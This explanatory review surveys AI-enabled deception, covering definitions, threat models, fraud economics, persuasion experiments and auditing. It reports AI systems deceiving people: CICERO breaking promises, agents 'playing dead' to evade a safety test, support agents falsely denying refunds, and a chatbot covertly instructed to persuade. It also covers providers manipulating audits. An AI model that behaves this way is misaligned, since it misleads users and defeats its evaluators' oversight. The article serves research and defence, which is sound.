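# How AI could be used to deceive people and auditors: threat models, evidence and verification

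## What counts as deceiving someone with AI, and who can be deceived?

Deception with artificial intelligence (AI) includes both people using AI systems to make others believe something false and AI systems whose own behaviour has that effect. The deceived party can be a shopper, a loan officer, a regulator or the engineer who tests a system before its release. Much of the concern is about large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and write replies to users. A single model can hold a conversation with a stranger, edit a bank statement and give reasons for its own answers. Security researchers, philosophers and auditors use the word "deception" in slightly different ways.

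### Two definitions, and an objection to both

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, defined deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. Several later papers start from that wording. "Systematic" means that the false beliefs have to follow from a regular pattern in the system's behavior that promotes the other outcome, so a stray mistake doesn't count. Their main example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then reported to Germany that it was ready to attack. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be honest, but the false promise served the goal of winning the game.

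None of this requires CICERO to have wanted or believed anything. Park and colleagues treat it as controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and goals, and to manage risk they ask only whether the same behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. Some critics say language models only play roles, but Park and colleagues reply that a model playing a deceptive role can still do harm.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same main title by a team based largely at Peking University, takes its definition from signalling theory, which biologists developed to study how animals mislead one another. A signaller sends a signal *Y*; a receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive under three conditions:

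- *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
- *A* is a reasonable thing to do for someone who believes *X*;
- *X* conflicts with what the signaller itself believes.

This definition requires more than Park and colleagues' does. They count a chatbot as deceptive if it repeats common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis. Under the signalling definition, someone would have to show what the chatbot gains when a listener acts on the claim. Like Park and colleagues, the survey avoids attributing intention to machines, but its last condition refers to the signaller's belief, so anyone applying it to a language model must first decide what the model believes. Oddly, a dealer who sells a painting as genuine while thinking it is a forgery meets all three conditions even if the painting turns out to be genuine. Park and colleagues' definition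 would not cover that sale, because the buyer believes nothing false.

Other researchers doubt that deception can be defined without referring to mental states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an agent with no beliefs "can't really mislead", and that calling a system strategically deceptive already describes it in terms of beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues include intention in their definition, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates as follows: S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it.

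Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a related concern with an example in which one coin flip decides whether a system will trade on insider information and a second decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades and hides the trade. The record of such a run looks like deceit, but the second flip is independent of the first, and nothing selects the concealment for what it achieves. Shkolnikov concludes that Park and colleagues' definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone. The example is a good reason not to judge from a single run. It is a weaker objection to Park and colleagues' definition, which requires a systematic link to an outcome. Over many runs, the false reports are unrelated to whether the system has something to hide, so the definition would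 exclude them.

How far a definition of deception needs to refer to mental states depends on its use. A researcher who wants to build a lie detector for language models has to establish what the model takes to be true. A lender given a payslip forged with AI doesn't need to, because the forger is a person whose intent is not in doubt, and the lender loses the same money whatever happened inside the software.

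### Malicious use, misbehaviour and plain error

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the same sentence can have several causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but go along with what the user seems to think, because training rewarded agreement. Or the false belief may serve an objective the model is pursuing, such as keeping the user engaged. The company that sells the supplement may also have told the chatbot to make the claim, a cause the paper leaves aside.

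The company's instruction makes this a case of malicious use, in which a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Shkolnikov argues that the deceptive objective then belongs to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for its expected effect. If nobody asked for the falsehood and the model produces it because agreement or engagement is rewarded, the system misleads by itself. A model that merely fills a gap in its information has made a plain error, which researchers call a hallucination. The main distinction in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, is between "intentional misuse" and "unintended system behavior", which includes both misbehaviour and failures of ability.

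Researchers disagree about whether hallucination counts as deception. Shi and colleagues adopt Park and colleagues' definition and count hallucination as "behavioral deception", a misleading output that arises as a side effect of training. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* counts it as deception only if it passes three tests. The false signal must become more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, it must recur reliably in similar contexts, and controlled experiments must show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. Under these tests, a model that invents academic references because it has no real ones is making an error, even if an invented reference happens to impress a user. The survey calls the inventions deception once they appear consistently wherever they win trust.

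The narrower usage is better for anyone who has to respond. Better data and calibration reduce hallucination, but a system that misleads when that is advantageous calls for adversarial testing, and a human fraudster calls for checks that don't depend on the model behaving well. Shi and colleagues accept that remedies differ between the two ends of their scale. The choice of words also affects the statistics. They classify 58 per cent of the 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) in their review as tests of behavioural deception, but the survey would classify many of those as tests of error.

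### What a threat model contains

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it. A threat model is a written description of that adversary, including its goal and what it can see, change and know. It also estimates the resources an attempt would take and defines in advance what will count as success.

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, studied a simple scam that is common on buy-and-sell sites. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers.

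- *Adversary:* anyone who can pay for a commercial language model and write it ordinary instructions.
- *Goal:* a fee of $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery if the buyer balks.
- *Access:* the seller's side of the chat. The adversary cannot alter the model or the buyer's payment app.
- *Knowledge:* whatever the buyer types. The buyer, for their part, has no independent way to check that the furniture exists.
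- *Cost:* about 2.5 cents of computing per payment, leaving out the accounts and listings that a real scammer would need.
- *Success:* the buyer sends money before anything arrives.

On these terms the scam succeeded in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations across ten models. Language models also played the buyers, so the figure measures how readily commercial models will act as the seller and is poor evidence of how often people would pay. It is still relevant to the cost of running the scam, because having to pay people to talk to victims has traditionally limited this kind of fraud.

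Small changes in how a test defines the target or a successful deception change its result. Buyers who insisted on some sign that the seller was a person they could find paid in 21 per cent of the conversations in which the model complied, against 87 to 92 per cent for three less demanding types of buyer. In 188 conversations, the model stayed in the role of seller but agreed to take payment on delivery. A test that counted only refusals as safe would score all of these as safety failures, although no buyer lost money by paying in advance.

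Malicious use and misbehaviour can also occur in the same conversation. The instructions told the model to get the money but gave it no name or telephone number for the seller. When wary buyers asked for a name or number, some models made one up.

### Four situations

Four situations cover most of the ground. They differ in who deceives whom and in what the deceived party is able to check.

| Situation | Deceiver | Deceived party | What that party sees | What that party lacks |
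|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider misleads a person | A scammer, or someone who tampers with an AI adviser | A shopper, patient or investor | Messages, or an answer with reasons | Knowledge of who is behind them |
| An applicant or firm gives a reviewer fabricated evidence | A borrower or a company | A loan officer or other reviewer | A file of documents | The originals and the issuer's records |
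| A provider misleads the auditor of its AI system | The company that builds or runs the system | An auditor or regulator | The system's answers during the audit | The answers that ordinary users get |
| An AI system misleads its user's counterpart or its own evaluator | The system, without instructions to deceive | A customer, or the person testing the system | The system's replies | The process that produced them |

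Squire's marketplace scam belongs in the top row. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested fabricated evidence by giving three experienced loan reviewers packages of bank statements, payslips and tax forms in which AI agents had replaced the real holder's identity. Of the 132 judgements the reviewers returned, 14 contained a concern that traced to an actual edit. The reviewers had no originals for comparison, and nobody had told them that anything was wrong. The experiment cannot give a general detection rate because it used three reviewers and no genuine files, but it shows how little information a reviewer has when the documents are the only evidence.

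Providers have a different advantage in that they can often tell when someone is auditing them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool that lets regulators and researchers search advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the terms that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. A regulator who searched again would find fewer scams than the platform carried.

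In the bottom row, no human has to intend the deception. For example, a company's AI customer service agent may tell a customer that no refund is due when one is. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this with 112 cases in fields such as airline refunds and debt collection. The written policy entitles the customer to the remedy in 64 of them. In the other 48, a denial is correct, so the tester can distinguish false denials from justified ones. Evaluators can also be deceived. Park and colleagues describe AI agents that learned to "play dead" during a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants.

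That last case raises the question of whether a machine can be deceived. *AI Deception* allows for this and counts evaluation systems and other AI agents among possible receivers. When software checks something for a person, the false belief that matters in practice is usually the one the person forms from the software's result.

### Auditors, access and explanations

An auditor is an independent party that examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluator is anyone who measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, and may well work for the provider. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. They propose four AI Assurance Levels,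 which grade confidence in an audit. At the top level, an auditor could rule out both honest error and significant deception by the company.

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends the system chosen inputs and sees only its answers. For example, an auditor testing a bank's loan-approval model might submit several hundred applications and compare the approval rates for two groups. If the model approves 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of the other, the difference, known as the demographic parity gap, is 8 percentage points. The model passes if the gap is within an agreed tolerance. This result is valid only if the bank returns the answers that real applicants would get. One safeguard is the canary query, a question whose true answer the auditor already has from another source, such as the provider's public service. If the reply to a canary has been altered, the auditor can detect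 the manipulation by comparing it with the known answer.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a system's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture, training data and internal computations. Gray-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include a model's intermediate reasoning or samples of internal logs. Most outside evaluations today have only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. White-box access allows much deeper analysis, but it exposes a company's most valuable property, and the auditor must still find out whether the company has left out anything relevant.

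An explanation is an account, given with an AI system's output, of why the system produced it. A medical support tool might recommend a treatment and list the symptoms that point to it, so that the doctor can judge how far to trust the recommendation. But the explanation is also machine-generated, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) bases a threat model on this possible mismatch. The adversary cannot change the question or the answer, and can only influence how the explanation presents a wrong answer. The attack succeeds if the user continues to trust that answer. A provider can also use explanations to deceive an auditor through fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear to respect ethical or legal standards.

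## Why might AI make deception a bigger threat than before?

Forgery, confidence tricks and cheating on inspections are all much older than AI, so the claim that AI makes deception a bigger threat needs an argument. The usual argument is economic and has five premises:

- *Cost:* AI lowers the price of producing a convincing falsehood.
- *Quality:* the result is about as convincing as the work of a skilled person, or more so.
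- *Tailoring:* a deceiver can fit each falsehood to its target.
- *Scale:* someone who can do this once can do it thousands of times with little extra effort.
- *Checking:* finding out whether a message, document or claim is true remains slow and expensive.

If all five premises hold, more people have the means to deceive, each of them can try more often, and the people who check for deception fall behind. But not every deception depends on all five. Forging a single bank statement, for instance, doesn't require scale. The evidence is also stronger for some premises than for others.

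### From forecast to measurement

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out most of this argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, when they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They reasoned instead from two properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, once trained, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it complete many more instances of the task. Efficiency lets more people carry out an attack, and scalability lets those who already could do so attack far more often. As a result, some targets become worth attacking for the first time.

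Brundage and colleagues' main example was phishing, in which a fraudster sends messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy. Ordinary phishing sends a generic message to a huge number of people and makes money despite a very low success rate. Spear phishing works better because the attacker researches one person and poses as a friend or colleague, but that takes skilled labour. Attackers therefore had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving a few convincingly. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to weaken this trade-off, and thought an attacker might no longer even need to speak the target's language. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already given a small demonstration, with a system that wrote tweets around a user's interests and persuaded many users to click on a link that could have been malicious.

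The 2018 forecast was more mixed about checking. Recording and authentication technology still had an edge over forgery, but detecting misleading news and images was an unsolved problem. Defenders can also gain from automation, because some checks work better at scale. A spam filter run by a large email provider protects all of its users at once and improves with the data they generate.

The 2018 report assumed a human attacker using AI as a tool. In 2023 Park and colleagues added what they called learned deception, which a system such as CICERO acquires in training. They treated it as a third source of falsehoods, alongside chatbot errors and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). A fraudster could use such a system to run individualised scams at scale, and the system could also mislead the people who test it. Park and colleagues compared the second risk to Volkswagen programming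 its engines to lower their emissions only when regulators were testing the cars. That fraud worked because the engine software could recognise a test, not because falsehoods were easy to produce or tailor. The worry about deceived evaluators therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about checking.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites studies of how often AI fools people. In one study, people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77 per cent of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its successors are unlikely to be easier to spot. Many tools for making fakes are free or cheap, need no expertise and can be used anonymously.

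The same review found that methods for detecting AI-generated content had not kept pace. Warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the rate at which viewers correctly identified them from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Detection software performed about 50 per cent worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard test sets. The evidence on personalised messages was mixed. Some studies found that they shifted opinion by about 3 percentage points more than generic ones, while others found little or no difference.

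None of these figures measures how much harm AI adds. Reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen since 2021, but Bengio and colleagues found no systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are, partly because embarrassed victims do not report them. They wrote that the use of AI to manipulate people has been documented outside the laboratory but is not yet widespread. The claims about cost and quality now have good support, but there is no reliable count to establish that deception has become a bigger problem overall.

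### When does a fraud pay?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much a fall in cost could matter by itself. Suppose that a person considering a fraud gains *G* if it succeeds, pays a penalty *F* if someone detects it, and spends *c* on the fake either way. If the chance of detection is *d*, the average profit per attempt is

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dF* − *c*

and the fraud pays when this is above zero. Let *G* be $500, *F* $2,000 and *d* 10 per cent. The forger can expect $450 from the chance of success and must set $200 against it for the chance of a penalty. That leaves $250 before the cost of the fake. If a convincing fake costs $300, the forger loses $50 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the same fraud earns $245, even though the reviewers are exactly as good at their job as before.

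Setting the profit to zero and solving for *d* gives the detection rate needed to deter the fraud:

*d* = (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *F*)

The detection rate needed to deter faking rises from 8 per cent (200/2,500) when a fake costs $300 to about 20 per cent (495/2,500) when it costs $5. Reviewers who catch one fake in ten therefore catch enough to deter the $300 fake, but only about half of what is needed to deter the $5 one. If they cannot improve, the penalty would have to rise from $2,000 to more than $4,450 to deter the cheaper fake.

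The model also reproduces the 2018 prediction about new targets. At a 10 per cent detection rate and a $2,000 penalty, a fraud that needs a $300 fake is worthwhile only if it brings in more than about $556. With a $5 fake, the threshold drops to about $228.

Once a fake costs only $5, making it cheaper hardly matters, since even a free one would raise the necessary detection rate only to 20 per cent. Making it more convincing has more effect. If better fakes halve the chance of detection to 5 per cent, the average profit rises from $245 to $370. Anonymity matters even more. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make attacks harder to trace, and a fraudster whom nobody can trace pays no penalty even when the fake is spotted. With *F* at zero, reviewers would have to catch 99 per cent of the $5 fakes to make the fraud unprofitable, compared with 40 per cent of the $300 ones.

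Real fraud differs from the model in ways that could make the threat smaller or larger. Many people would not forge a document for any amount of money. Attempts are also not independent, because a reviewer who spots one fake may recognise others made in the same way, which makes sending out thousands risky. On the other hand, reviewers have to pay to check every file, genuine or forged, and the formula leaves out this cost.

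### Is production cost the real limit?

The main objection to the economic argument is that making false content was never the hard part. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued on these grounds that fears about AI and misinformation were "overblown". A larger supply matters only if people want more misinformation than they can already find. The internet has plenty of it, mostly free, but the average user consumes very little. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. People can also pay attention to only a limited number of things.

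They also doubted that higher quality or better tailoring would make misinformation much more of a threat. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fake images, and journalists and fact-checkers have more trouble with genuine pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the improved fakes. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. A language model can tailor a message to one voter, but someone still has to pay to put it in front of that voter.

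Evidence from the 2024 elections supports this view. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed that evidence and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur. It also cited an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much exposure barely changes people's minds, making advertisements cheaper is unlikely to do much more.

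Bengio and colleagues accept part of the objection. They note that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and that only around 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, since it leaves out AI content that nobody recognised.

In the cost model, the objection is that *c* includes the cost of reaching the target as well as the cost of making the fake. If $250 of the original $300 went on reaching the target and $50 on making the fake, and AI cuts the $50 to $5, the total is still $255 and the fraudster still loses $5 on average.

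Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce. But they argue that making falsehoods easier to produce, better or more closely tailored won't do much to change what the public believes, because people's attention and demand for falsehoods are limited, however many are produced. This is a strong argument about mass persuasion, at least in the wealthy democracies that supply most of their evidence.

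This objection is much weaker when applied to a forged payslip. The payslip doesn't have to compete with the news for attention, because it needs only one reader, a loan officer whose job is to read it. Nor does the loan officer have to want it to be genuine. The same is true of a false statement that a company submits to its auditor. In these cases, the premises about cost, quality and checking still hold, and scale adds to the threat but isn't necessary for it. However, people could already forge documents with ordinary editing software, so that part of the objection still applies. How much AI adds there depends on how much skill and time a convincing forgery used to take.

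Scams fall in between. *Misinformation reloaded?* lists them, along with identity theft, as separate problems that alarm about misinformation could overshadow. A scammer still has to find victims, but a buyer who answers a listing, as in Squire's furniture scam, has already given the scammer their attention. In 2023 the paper set aside the idea that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, according to Bengio and colleagues. This shows that people will hold long conversations with software, but most of these users know it is software, so it is only indirect evidence about scams.

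### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people discredit genuine evidence against them. Once everyone knows that software can produce a convincing recording, someone who appears in a real one can dismiss it as AI-generated. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues also warned that forgeries might make it easier for people to deny allegations against them.

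The Atlantic Council (2024), a research institute in Washington, described a viral claim from that year's US presidential campaign that photographs of Kamala Harris's crowds must be fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the people. The plane was actually angled away from them. Thousands of people had seen the crowds and journalists had taken their own photographs, so anyone could check the claim. A recording of a private telephone call can't be checked this way, because the call has no outside witnesses.

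*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely denying real scandals. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals and then read invented responses in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These denials raised support for the politician across partisan groups, and raised it more than apologizing or staying silent did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and a further experiment found that fact-checking could eliminate the increase in support.

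The difference between text and video fits poorly with the view that deepfakes are what make denial possible. Written stories have never carried much proof of their own authenticity, and nobody needs AI to call one false. The denials failed for video, where AI was supposed to help them. However, the experiments predate the wide availability of realistic video generators, when most people still had good reason to trust a video, so the video result is the one most likely to have changed.

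Simon and Altay call the liar's dividend "real" but doubt that AI adds much to it. Politicians have always tried to discredit unwelcome evidence, and whether the public believes them depends mostly on party loyalty and how much people already trust them. Investigators can also look for witnesses or for pictures of the same event from other angles, and courts have similar resources. A jury convicted one man charged over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol even though his lawyer suggested that the evidence against him might be AI-generated.

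These replies work better for public events than for private ones. Where a single record is the main evidence, a plausible denial can reduce the expected penalty for fraud. In the cost model with a $5 fake, suppose that half of those whose fraud is detected avoid the penalty by denying that the evidence is genuine, though they still lose the $500. The average penalty falls from $2,000 to $1,000, and the detection rate needed to deter fraud rises from about 20 to 33 per cent. Honest people are also harmed, because they may have to prove that their records are genuine.

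### Making claims checkable

Production costs are unlikely to rise again, so much of the research on defence is about checking. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which several people from the 2018 report helped to write, set out an influential programme for checking the companies that build AI. More than 80 organisations had published ethical principles, but the principles were not binding and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was following them. Critics called this "ethics washing". The paper compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind its safety, not because the manufacturer advertises how much it cares.

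They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. For example, "We delete customers' documents within 30 days" is verifiable if someone outside the company can inspect the systems that delete them, while "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to test. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, and they expected certainty to vary from claim to claim.

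They grouped the ways of supporting such claims under three headings, with ten recommendations in all:

- *Institutions:* audits by third parties; exercises in which a "red team" looks for flaws as an attacker would; payments to outsiders who find bias or safety problems; and shared reports of incidents.
- *Software:* audit trails that record how developers built and used a system; research on interpretability, which aims to make a model's workings understandable; and methods of machine learning that protect private data.
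- *Hardware:* secure chips; precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses; and public funding for computing power, so that academics can test what companies claim.

A developer may have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data or details that would help criminals, but it can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor with privileged and secure access can examine the material without publishing it and report whether the developer's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, and that it was unclear whether companies, the industry as a whole or taxpayers should pay. They added that auditors would need their own incentives to be truthful, such as a reputation to protect. They therefore recommended a modest step, a task force to study how to conduct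 and fund such audits.

The 2020 programme matters to the economic argument because better checks raise the chance of detecting a false claim and can also make honesty worthwhile. A company that can prove it tests its systems carefully gives its rivals less reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind. But some important claims cannot be verified at all, and the programme holds that governments and standards bodies would still have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

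Much of the programme is also designed for developers who want people to believe them but lack the means to prove their case. A developer that intends to deceive is harder to deal with, because it may control the records, what the auditor can access, and which version of the system the auditor sees. If the company could have rewritten the audit trail, the auditor is in much the same position as a loan officer who has an applicant's bank statements but can't call the bank to check them.

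## How well can AI persuade and defraud people?

The economic argument assumes that an AI system can be about as convincing as a skilled person. Researchers have tested this in written conversation by comparing AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 paid participants held text conversations with a persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software assigned them at random to an AI model or a human, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics, and each persuader's effect is the difference from that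 group.

To find people who could out-persuade the AI models, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by providing information.

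| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

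Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Even so, a commercial model tied with coached international debaters at their own speed, which is good evidence for the premise about quality.

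The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much (the ratio was nearly three in the paper's first version, from June 2026). Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The money was a small windfall, and the canvassers had to write rather than speak, so the result may not hold for larger sums or doorstep conversations.

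Other experiments found that AI persuades well, though the effect depends on the topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which a chat of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is less than a third of the shift on policy in the British experiments, perhaps because people have firmer views about candidates.

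### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose, so the persuader is guaranteed an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the topics themselves. They were interested in a provider that quietly alters its own chatbot to influence users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those claims were hard to miss, but users might not notice subtler changes.

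Velez and colleagues built a service similar to ChatGPT and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- *Covert:* for eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
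- *Overt:* users had the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.
- *Control:* users had the unmodified chatbot throughout.

The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it and partly because it is easy to bring up in conversations about work and money.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions normally vary), while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift would have been about 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 in the overt group. The margin of error on the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on that measure.

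The overt result was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 per cent of the distance from one end to the other. This is very close to the figure of about 13 per cent that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI in the British experiments. The two teams therefore agree on what AI can do once a persuasive conversation is under way, but they differ in how often they arranged for such a conversation to happen.

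### Why did covert persuasion do so much worse?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The covert chatbot had trouble getting people to do either.

It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the covert group had not encountered the subject, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy to the service for all participants. Even then, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

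Their figures allow a rough breakdown of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Adjusting for this doubles the effect, from 0.034 to 0.068. Timing may account for another doubling, because the overt group answered the survey straight after the conversation, whereas people in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the adjusted effect was 0.14. The overt conversation was still about 2.6 times as effective. The strength of the message could explain this remaining gap, since sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the overt one.

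The timing estimate is the least reliable of these, because people who happened to discuss the economy on the last day may differ from everyone else. Velez and colleagues warn against treating it as a causal effect. They ruled out weak models as the explanation with a separate experiment, in which the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one direct conversation.

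Some people in the covert group seem to have noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. On average, the group rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it, although their use did not measurably fall. Participants in the overt conversation recognised the attempt far more clearly, but they also changed their minds far more. The covert campaign appears to have been less persuasive mainly because secrecy kept its arguments short and rare.

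A provider determined to influence its users could go further than the experiment, which tested only a change of instructions. It could train a model to be more persuasive or bias the sources the model draws on. But views on basic income were easy to shift, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues. Users also rarely bring up politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Even so, a shift of a single point could decide a close election.

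These limits matter much less to a scammer, who chooses the subject of the conversation and can stick to it. The persuasion experiments with a guaranteed audience are therefore a better guide than the covert experiment to what happens after someone answers a fraudulent message. The covert experiment is more useful for judging what a provider could do to the public unnoticed.

### Does AI persuade people of false things?

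Someone who comes to support a policy after reading accurate facts has been persuaded but not deceived. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the persuaders' accuracy with an automated system that picked out factual claims and checked them by searching the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Participants were very poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones. Participants weren't randomly assigned to hear false claims, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. It does suggest that audiences do little to penalize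 a persuader who lies or is careless about the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

One team hid from participants whether the persuader was a machine, and the other hid the chatbot's instructions, but neither set out to make people believe particular falsehoods. Experiments in which an AI system gives misleading reasons for a wrong answer test deception more directly.

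The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. This is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but it matters less for fraud because the victim only has to believe the story until the money has gone.

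### How much reported fraud involves AI?

The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2 per cent of about a million complaints and 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

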